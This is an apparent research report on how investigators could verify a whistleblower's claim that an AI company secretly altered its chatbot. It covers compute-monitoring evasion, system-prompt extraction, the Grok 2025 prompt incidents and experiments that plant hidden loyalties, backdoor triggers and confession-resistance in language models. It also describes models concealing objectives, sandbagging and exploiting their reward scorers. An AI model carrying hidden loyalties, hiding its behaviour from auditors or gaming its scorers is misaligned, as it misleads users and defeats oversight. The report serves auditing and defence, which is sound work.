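The provider would first check each job's total calculations, its calculations per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job that exceeded the limits on all three would count as training, and a job that exceeded only one or two would count as possible training. The limit on total calculations would be 10²⁴, compared with the legal threshold of 10²⁶, so that the check would still catch the pieces of a divided run.

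The provider would then add up the customer's suspect jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total passed the legal threshold, or the jobs were fast enough to reach it within three or four years, somebody would inspect them. Adding fake activity to disguise the jobs would be of limited use, because the customer can't remove the calculations that training requires.

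The proposal depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. That requires identity checks. If the customer uses several cloud companies, those companies would also have to pool their reports, and they currently do so only in part. The proposal would also fail if a run could be split into pieces that train with almost no communication between them.

Seferis and Fist reason through these cases but do not test them on real workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents and tests a method for one step, distinguishing training from other work on each machine. Disguise is still a problem at that step. Kimpson and colleagues cite a classifier based on chip readings whose accuracy fell from 98.2% to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

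The method would be of little use in the invented case even if it worked perfectly. At an H100's rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, 2,000 chips would perform at most 3.4 × 10²⁴ calculations in ten days, about 3% of the legal threshold of 10²⁶. They would exceed the speed limit, since about 530 H100s could reach 10²⁶ calculations in three years, but so would many of the company's ordinary jobs. The proposal is meant to expose customers who hide that they are training large models, whereas a frontier AI company trains them openly.

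### Can a frontier-scale site be hidden?

Rahman (2026) states in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden because they use too much power and space. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI says only that they are hard to hide, and notes that building one can involve thousands of people. The weaker claim is probably right for a site of several hundred megawatts. Epoch AI's data centre hub covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%), but most of the rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites. It acknowledges that it could miss many sites below 100 MW.

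Satellites cannot reliably detect data centres below about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A data centre at that limit needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every one above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. They do not rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could also escape detection if someone actively concealed it. The hypothetical run would need only about 4 MW, so satellites would probably miss it even in a building of its own.

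Developers can also spread one run over several places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple nearby buildings, and calculates that a 10 GW run could be divided among 23 sites up to thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use at least 300 MW, so an analyst could still find them all, but satellite images would not show that they were training the same model. Rahman argues that much smaller sites could weaken satellite and power monitoring, although the loss of efficiency would make large runs considerably more expensive.

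The user of a publicly known data centre may still be secret. AI companies often rent their computing, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular data centre is often confidential. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google Omaha but marks this as speculative. Colossus 2 has three known users, and a photograph of the roof cannot show which of them is running a given job.

### Capacity and use

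Colossus 1 shows how little overhead images can reveal about who is using a data center. In May 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to take over all of the site's computing capacity, more than 300 MW. Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic had moved in by mid-June, but an image from that time showed no major changes since February except some new solar panels. Epoch AI knew about the new user only from the announcement. If a change of user across an entire site isn't visible from above, a ten-day job on 2,000 chips won't be either.

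Every frontier AI company has enough chips for the invented run, whether or not the allegation is true, so evidence that the accused company does too has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Images are more useful for testing the details of an employee's account. If the employee says that the run took place in a particular building in March, and a satellite image from April shows the building without a roof, that part of the account is wrong. An image showing that the building was finished and its cooling was running would only weakly support the account, since someone making up the story could have named any working data centre. To connect the building to the run, an investigator would need records of which chips were assigned to which jobs, which only the company or its cloud provider is likely to have.

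## Can a chatbot's public behaviour reveal a hidden system prompt?

The employee in the invented case also says that a version of the altered model runs in the company's public chatbot, which anyone with an account can question. If the company altered the chatbot through its system prompt, an outsider has a fair chance of finding out. The same text precedes every conversation, so it can affect many answers, and models sometimes repeat it when users ask. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok suspected hidden instructions several times in 2025. They were right in February and May, but in July they seem to have blamed an instruction that did not exist.

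### Grok in 2025

In February, X users found a line in Grok's search instructions that shielded Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. They could quote it exactly because, according to Fortune (2025), xAI left Grok's system prompts open for users to read. The Decoder (2025) first reported the finding with the caution "if confirmed", and it was confirmed the same day. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk was not involved at any point, though outsiders have only his word for these last two claims.

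xAI removed the line, but the answers did not go back to normal. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) says that Grok's replies about Musk and Trump stayed softer, and that tests in April no longer produced the earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed again. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control outside the prompt. Nobody has established the cause.

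On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users had asked about a baseball player's salary, the renaming of HBO's streaming service and a picture of a dog. A New York Times reporter documented the replies first, and CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed the pattern. Most observers suspected the system prompt was the cause. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who pointed out that someone who wanted to change a chatbot very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit its prompt.

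They were right. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. The company did not name the person or, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, say what had happened to the staff involved. It also never released the altered text, according to *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025). Outsiders therefore know that the instruction existed and what it concerned, but not its wording, its author or whether anyone senior approved it.

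By July xAI was publishing its prompts, so users could argue about the wording. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described complaints about a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That same week Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three occasions in 2025 when xAI served X users a modified prompt, two of which the company blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Users could read the published prompt and the offensive posts, but they had to rely on xAI's account of how the prompt had led to the posts.

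When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch found the same pattern on other disputed subjects. The Decoder reported that Grok 4 did not search for Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

In *Grok*, the independent AI researcher Willison (2025) reproduced Grok's searches for Musk's posts on his first attempt, then looked for the obvious explanation, a line in the system prompt telling Grok to follow its owner. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The behaviour also depended on the wording of the question. Grok searched Musk's posts when asked "Who do you support" but produced a long comparison of both sides when asked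 "who should one support". When another user asked the first question, Grok searched for its own past statements and gave the opposite answer. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinions because it could identify who had made it.

xAI agreed on 15 July, and added a line telling Grok not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. So the favouritism was real, but it probably did not come from an instruction. Outsiders still can't tell whether something in the model's training had encouraged it.

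### Recovering a prompt and checking that it is real

Researchers recover a system prompt mostly by asking the model for it in many different ways. The result is hard to trust, because a language model can write a convincing system prompt whether or not it has one. During the May episode, CNBC asked Grok if it was programmed to promote "white genocide", and the answer was no. The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got the opposite answer, along with the supposed text of the instruction. xAI's later admission showed that the denial was wrong but did not confirm that Tufekci's text was genuine.

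One check is to ask for the prompt repeatedly and see whether the replies agree, since invented text should vary more than text the model is repeating from a real prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated this with an AI agent that questioned 41 commercial models in January 2026. They scored how closely the replies matched in meaning, both when the agent repeated one approach and when it switched to another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they counted 0.7 or more as a success, and all 41 models reached that threshold.

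That result is weaker than it sounds. Only Grok produced the actual text of a prompt. About 29% of the recovered prompts were detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general advice to be helpful and harmless. The researchers reached the models through a service for developers, who normally write their own system prompts, so some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal.

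Consistent replies can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one no matter how the agent asked, probably because their training data included text from other companies' models. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between replies closely tracked accuracy in tests where they knew the real prompt, but they acknowledge that where no prompt is public, their score measures only agreement.

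Comparing the recovered text with a published prompt is a better check. The text that the agent recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the version on xAI's GitHub page, and it had the right structure, the principle of "maximal truthfulness" and details of a subscription product. The score measures how similar the two texts are in overall meaning, not the share of words that match. A recovered prompt could therefore score 0.89 and still lack the one sentence an investigator is looking for.

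The most reliable check is to look inside software the company has sent to its users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs partly on the user's own computer, and others had already extracted its prompts from the installed program. One of the prompts that Zheng and colleagues recovered by questioning scored 0.94 against the extracted copy. For most chatbots, companies keep the prompts on their own servers, where outsiders can't inspect them.

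Sometimes a company publishes its hidden instructions by mistake. In October 2026, the data-deletion company Redact found instructions for an AI in the source code of WhatsApp's help pages, where they were not visible on screen. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder (Saltman, 2026), reports that Redact read all 545 linked pages and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless, but one told the AI not to suggest contacting a data-protection regulator to people who couldn't delete their accounts. Another told it not to mention privacy law to anyone who had brought up a lawyer, even if the user raised the subject. WhatsApp's European privacy policy tells users that they may complain to a regulator.

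Redact had a commercial interest in the story because it sells a service to people worried about their data, but its evidence hardly depends on its honesty. The Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, has a copy from 9 October with the text and one from 18 October without it. WhatsApp also told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that it did not want the chatbot giving legal advice, and that a bug had exposed them. That confirmation adds much more than another article such as *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026), which relies mainly on Redact's post. The archived pages show what instructions WhatsApp wrote, but not how often the chatbot followed them.

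### Is the published prompt the one in use?

A company could publish one prompt and use another. The published version may also be out of date, or cover the app but not the website. Kröger and Barkett describe a test called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues developed to find out whether a service uses a known prompt. The investigator needs access to the same model without the company's prompt, usually through the interface the company sells to developers. The investigator adds the published prompt to this model, asks it and the public chatbot the same questions many times, and turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then compares the average list from each source.

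The two sets of answers will differ somewhat by chance, even if the prompts are the same. To find out how much, the program repeatedly mixes the answers, splits them in half at random and compares the halves. If the halves differ as much as the real sets do in fewer than 5% of the splits, the program reports that the prompts are different.

Kröger and Barkett adapted the method to detect political steering. They took the published Grok 4 prompt, wrote a second version biased towards a conservative Christian worldview, and compared 50 pairs of answer sets. The test flagged all 37 pairs in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they matched. But they tried only one biased version, and the test is so sensitive that a typing error in a prompt can produce a positive result. A public chatbot may also differ from the reference copy because it has access to web search, earlier conversations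 or the user's location. A positive result therefore shows only that something differs, and an investigator still has to read the answers to see whether the difference favours anyone.

### A sound test of the answers

Suppose the public chatbot in the invented case won't reveal its prompt. An investigator can still test whether its answers favour the chief executive, but should decide before starting which questions to ask, how many times to ask them and what counts as favouritism. Millions of people use a popular chatbot and post its strangest replies, so some of those replies will look like favouritism by chance. The questions might cover a lawsuit against the company, a rival's products and a proposed law that the chief executive opposes. People who don't know which chatbot wrote each answer should score them.

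The next step is to compare the answers with controls. The mango question was a control topic for Grok, and questions about other chief executives would serve the same purpose here. Rival companies' chatbots can serve as control models, which helps to rule out ordinary training bias. Kröger and Barkett cite many studies in which language models tend to lean left on social issues, so a left-leaning answer from one chatbot is poor evidence of a secret instruction. The most useful control is the same model without the company's system prompt. If only the public chatbot favours the chief executive, its prompt or other settings are the likely cause, but if both do, the cause may be in the weights.

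Testers need to repeat a question because a chatbot can answer it differently each time. If an instruction affects a fraction *p* of answers, the probability of seeing no effect in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the instruction affects 5% of answers, testers need at least 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing its effect. The probability of missing it is about 4.8% after 59 trials and slightly above 5% after 58.

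| Share of answers affected | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Each trial should be a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, or the trials will not be independent. Finding no hits is also evidence, because it makes a hidden instruction less likely. If an unaltered chatbot would never produce a hit, 59 answers without one have a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 for the claim that an instruction affects 5% of answers to these questions. An investigator who had put the probability of that claim at 31% would lower it to about 2%. The result is much weaker evidence against an instruction that affects one answer in a thousand, or one that applies only to certain users.

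These figures hold only if a hit is unmistakable, like a lecture on South Africa in reply to a question about baseball. Praise for a chief executive is ambiguous, because an unaltered chatbot will sometimes praise him too. If the unaltered chatbot praises him in 10% of answers and the hidden instruction raises the rate to 15%, the investigator would need nearly 700 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

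The investigator should save every conversation in full, including those that don't show the suspected behaviour, with the date, time, account type and the model name shown on screen. It is even better if someone else holds a copy. Many of Grok's replies were deleted within hours in May 2025, and WhatsApp removed its hidden notes within ten days of Redact's discovery.

Even a well-recorded hit may have an innocent cause, and web search is a common one. xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", so an answer that looked like a hidden persona came from other people's posts. Users can also insert text themselves. In August 2026, IBTimes UK (2026) reported that offensive Grok posts about Musk came from users exploiting a loophole involving their profile descriptions. Later that month, Grok gave bizarre replies that The American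 Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch. An investigator can detect some of these causes by repeating the question from a new account with web search turned off.

### Detecting that a model has changed

If the employee says the company altered the chatbot on a particular date, the investigator can look for a change around then. Comparing ordinary answers is a crude way to do this. A model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then choosing one. Some developer interfaces report the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record those probabilities. They repeat this and test whether the average probabilities have changed.

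The probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because identical requests may run on different chips or alongside different users' requests. The test therefore compares many readings from before and after. In experiments on small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although it did much worse with LoRA, a common technique that makes smaller changes to the weights. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the other methods evaluated.

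The researchers then monitored 189 live services hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, including one to Grok 4. To limit false alarms, they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above a service's normal variation. With the usual 5% threshold, a daily test would give about 18 false alarms a year. When they asked companies about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

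The method cannot show what changed, because a new system prompt, a round of fine-tuning and a move to different hardware can all shift the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a paper on cheaper tests, likewise tests only whether the model differs between two dates, whatever the reason. Companies update their models often, so a change on the alleged date only weakly supports the employee's story unless changes on other dates are rare. Finding no change would count against the story, but only if the developer interface and the public chatbot run the same model with the same prompt.

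Companies can also make the monitoring harder. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway reported probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on that gateway, which made one-token tests impossible there. A dishonest company could also recognise the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that swaps in another model for some requests, or sends suspicious-looking requests to the advertised model. It recommends test questions that look more like ordinary traffic than a lone "x" does.

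### The Volkswagen precedent

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Their software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests they had run for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

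The researchers had found a discrepancy but not the software. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a supposed fix. California's regulator retested them and found little improvement. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted to the software only after the two agencies made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

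## Can outside tests detect a loyalty trained into the weights?

In the invented case, the company may have fine-tuned the public chatbot and left the system prompt alone, so there would be no hidden text for a user to extract. The favouritism would show only in the model's answers, and whoever trained the model could have confined it to a few kinds of conversation. Researchers have trained loyalties into models to see whether outside tests would detect them. The tests usually missed a narrow loyalty, and knowing whom it served helped the testers only somewhat.

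### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger ran the most relevant experiment in May 2026. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They wanted each model to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on those views would help one particular politician, and to behave like an ordinary assistant in all other conversations.

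Some of the training conversations showed the model encouraging an extremist who supported the politician. Others showed it refusing a user without extreme intentions, or an extremist who supported a different politician, which taught it to show the loyalty more selectively. A 7B version trained without these refusals also showed the loyalty in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed the politician and in 19% of conversations about other politicians. With the refusals included, all three models showed it in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5% of conversations with users without extreme intentions and at most 1% of conversations about someone else.

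Lamerton and Roger then tested the models as an auditor would, using five techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, started its answer for it, started a supposedly private notepad for it, had it continue plain text with no chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at every level of auditor knowledge, for a total of 150. The table shows how many of those 150 revealed the loyalty.

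| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | Highest rate for one technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Level 2: models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Level 3: the trigger, but not the politician | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Level 4: the politician, but not the trigger | 7 | 5 | 9 | 17% |
| Level 5: both | 7 | 20 | 25 | 33% |

The 17% came from asking the 7B model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts. The other four techniques never worked on that model at level 4.

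The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a suspect model and has other models score the transcripts. Up to level 4, its scores hardly distinguished the altered models from unaltered ones.

### What a tip is worth

In these tests, knowing the beneficiary helped auditors more than knowing the trigger. Auditors who knew only the trigger got no hits in 450 replies, while those who knew only the politician got 21. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a reply counted only if it tied the loyalty to the right politician, and the level 4 questions already named him. That left less for the model to reveal.

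The employee in the invented case has named the chief executive, which puts an investigator at level 4. Asking the employee what triggers the favouritism would still be worthwhile, since knowing both facts nearly tripled the hits on the largest model. About half of the level 4 hits came from simply asking the model, which anyone with an account can do. The other techniques usually require a developer interface or a copy of the weights.

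An outsider would have more trouble than these figures suggest, because Lamerton and Roger knew which loyalty they had built into the model. An automated judge flagged 106 replies that seemed to reveal it, but when the researchers compared each reply with the real loyalty, only 71 matched. The judge was wrong about the other 35, partly because models under pressure tend to invent secret objectives. An investigator who didn't know the true loyalty could easily mistake an invented confession for a real one.

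A clean result is also weak evidence that a model has no such loyalty. The researchers trained three more 7B models on data in which harmful conversations made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. These models still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of matching conversations, but the level 4 tests produced only 2 hits in 450 replies, and one of the models passed all 150 of its tests.

### Why not try every combination?

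An auditor could in principle test every possible beneficiary with every possible trigger. If the auditor lists 50 of each, there are 2,500 combinations. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations per test. At that rate, the search would take 50,000 long conversations, plus another 50,000 with an unaltered model for comparison. A tip that names the beneficiary cuts the total from 100,000 to 2,000, and one that also names the trigger cuts it to 40.

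Even 100,000 automated conversations, which a wealthy regulator might be able to pay for, could miss the true trigger, because it can be a password or any combination of details about the user and the request. Passwords are also easier to install. Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model to declare its love for the politician whenever a user complained of being fed up with the sunset, a complaint an investigator would be unlikely to try. The model did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the narrow loyalty needed about 60,000.

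The loyalty in this experiment was narrow by design. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, it is still unknown whether anyone can build a model that looks for its own opportunities to help its principal. Such a model would presumably act on its loyalty more often, giving testers more chances to notice.

### Loyal-looking answers from unaltered models

At level 5, Petri simulated angry users who supported the politician and wanted to take drastic action. The researchers read the transcripts and found loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the altered 1.5B model, 10 of 20 with the 7B and 8 of 20 with the 32B. But the unaltered 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20. Some models will go along with an extreme user whichever politician that user supports. A tester who examined only the altered 1.5B model would have found eight loyal-looking conversations, with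 no way of knowing that the original model produced more.

A second control is to change the name. When the researchers repeated the five techniques on the 7B model at level 5, the real politician's name produced hits in 18% of replies, and four substitute names produced them in 4% to 8%. With 50 replies for each name, that is 9 hits against 2 to 4, which is suggestive but not overwhelming.

*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a write-up of a weekend project from July 2026, used the same idea on another 7B model that others had made loyal. The model denied the loyalty when asked directly. But when given business scenarios that differed only in the company's name, it recommended regulatory scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The write-up gives no result for an unaltered copy, which might have favored the same company for reasons unrelated to the loyalty.

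The hard part of testing a commercial chatbot this way is finding a control. Lamerton and Roger could download the original Qwen, but an outsider has no copy of the accused company's model from before the alleged change. The nearest substitute may be an older release or the version sold to developers. If the company made the same change to that model, the comparison will show no difference.

### Checking the training data

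Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. They took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. In the dataset with 12.5% harmful conversations, 5 of the 7 conversations that got the top rating were harmful. In the 6.25% dataset, 3 of 5 were harmful, and in the 3.125% dataset, 1 of 3 was.

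These samples are so small that one in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%. The model probably also missed most of the harmful conversations, since 100 random conversations should have included about 12, 6 and 3 of them. But a data check doesn't have to find everything, because one conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence is enough reason for someone to read the rest.

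The check is more promising than the black-box tests because it needed no tip. The rating model's instructions mentioned no politician, trigger or secret loyalty, whereas auditors who knew equally little found nothing when they questioned the finished models. An investigator who can get either the training data or more time with the chatbot should therefore choose the data. Getting the data usually takes legal power or the company's cooperation, and the investigator must also be sure that the company handed over the data it actually used.

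A more careful attacker could make the data harder to spot. Flattering remarks about a chief executive would stand out less than encouragement of violence, although an investigator who knew the executive's name could search for it. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to it, might defeat even that search. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that such data might evade their check entirely.

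*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) finds that base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants, can pick up subliminal signals in text, even when a model from a different family wrote it. In a real audit, though, auditors would have to decide how strong a signal counts as suspicious without knowing the right answer for any of the cases.

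The tool used for checking can also be tampered with. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 doctored examples were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a safety filter. If the chief executive is the suspect, an investigator should not rely on the company's own data monitor.

### Does access to the weights settle it?

Much of the evidence on white-box tests, which examine a model's weights or internal activity, comes from auditing games, in which researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and others try to find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. This limitation matters less here because a secret loyalty is by definition planted.

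In the best-known auditing game, from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger note that tools for reading the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while direct questions never did. Auditors did much worse in a later game about models that underperform on purpose, classifying only one of five correctly, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026).

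Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison more systematic. They produced 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained it further not to confess. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent guessed correctly in 35.5% of its runs. The rate rose to 58% with its most useful tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. One that pushed the suspect model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the model began reporting faults it didn't have. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than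 about two percentage points.

Even these figures overstate how well an outside investigator would do. The agent was allowed ten guesses, which is a lot, and all 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Most public chatbots also don't continue raw text, so anyone without special access can't use the best black-box tool.

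Newer white-box methods do better, but they need more than the weights. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. With the add-on attached to Sheshadri and colleagues' models, the agent reached the right answer 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The add-on also exposed several models that had been trained on harmless-looking and encrypted text to obey encrypted harmful requests. A check of the training data might miss this kind of attack.

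The add-on works only on models built from the same starting model, and is much less sensitive to behaviours the starting model already had. On a copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, it revealed 16 of 52 planted habits but never the objective behind them. It can also raise false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of replies from models that underperformed on purpose and in 15.8% of replies from similar models that did not, so the likelihood ratio for a single reply is only about 2.

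Other methods look for differences between the suspect and a clean version:

- Kocher and colleagues compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next word. Their method found more than a third of the hidden biases in one set of models without any targeted questions. It doesn't need the weights, but it does need the full scores, which public services don't reveal.
- 2vane, in *LoyalLens*, a small hackathon project, separated a loyal model from a clean one perfectly, even on questions that had nothing to do with the principal. The two models had identical training data except for about 120 words or parts of words, a match that no outsider could expect to obtain. The detector also has to be built afresh for each principal.
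- *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looked for the task on which someone had tampered with a model. Internal signals ranked every such task among the top three suspects only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison. Without them, white-box access gave no advantage over comparing the two models' outputs.

A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street shows how useful it is to have a clean original for comparison. The firm planted hidden triggers in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion weights, and let contestants send prompts and view internal activity. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes a contestant who spent about a month on that approach without success. On the last day, the contestant compared the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and soon solved one of the three. The altered model had learned to play Conway's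 Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, whenever it saw a bare grid of dots and letters. The other two remained unsolved.

In the invented case, the only clean original belongs to the company. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), which tests whether someone has stripped out a model's safety training, finds that supplying a fake original is enough to defeat its method. It proposes using a copy that the developer has cryptographically signed. That works when a third party has tampered with the model, but if the developer is the suspect, someone else needs to have recorded the signature before the dispute began.

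### The Pangu dispute

Outsiders have tested one insider's allegation about a model's weights. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released a language model called Pangu Pro MoE, along with its weights. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch.

HonestAGI compared the distribution of weights in each model's attention layers and found a correlation of 0.927. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) says that similar comparisons usually give no more than 0.7. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. HonestAGI's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

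Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. Its research lab said that it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own chips and, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, had followed the relevant standards when using other people's open-source code. Borrowing code, which is common and different from copying weights, would explain the copyright notice but not the correlation. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

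An anonymous writer who claimed to work at Huawei then posted a much more damaging account, also on GitHub. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's summary, the writer alleged that one team had repeatedly taken competitors' weights, first from Qwen and later from DeepSeek-V3, and presented them as its own work, while another team struggled to train models honestly. The writer had heard from colleagues that the first team "used many methods to wash away the Qwen watermark", including training on deliberately bad data.

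The account and the analysis support each other less than they seem to. Both appeared in the same place at about the same time, so someone could have written the account after reading the analysis. The watermark claim is hearsay by the writer's own description. It also makes the allegation harder to disprove, because a believer can take a strong match as proof of copying and a weak one as proof of a cover-up.

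HonestAGI compared the distribution of the numbers, which is a much looser test than matching the numbers themselves. Two models with similar designs and training methods might have similar distributions without any copying. A correlation of 0.927 is strong evidence of copying only if unrelated models rarely score that high. Unrelated pairs usually scored no higher than 0.7, but that means little unless the comparison included many pairs with similar designs. If one in five unrelated pairs reached 0.9, the result would have a likelihood ratio of at most 5. The public evidence makes copying more probable but does not prove it.

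Still, outsiders could argue about the numbers because Huawei and Alibaba had both released their models' weights. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a chatbot whose weights are private, because its answers don't reveal them.

Even an investigator who had the weights could not settle the invented case with a lineage test. A model fine-tuned to favour the chief executive and an innocent update would both closely match the company's ordinary model, because both descend from it. The test could help with the narrower claim that the public chatbot is "a version" of the private model, but only if the investigator had obtained both.

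## What can governments compel an AI company to hand over?

In the invented case, the accused company holds the clean original, the training data and the chip records. A government can order the company to produce them without first showing that the employee is right. US agencies usually do this with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, answers or testimony issued before any lawsuit. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

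### How a civil investigative demand works

The FTC's power to demand information comes from section 20 of the FTC Act. The commissioners first pass a resolution authorising investigations into a type of conduct. In November 2023 they passed one that covers AI products and services for ten years. A commissioner then signs each demand, which must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken. The FTC can send a demand to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant information, including people it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

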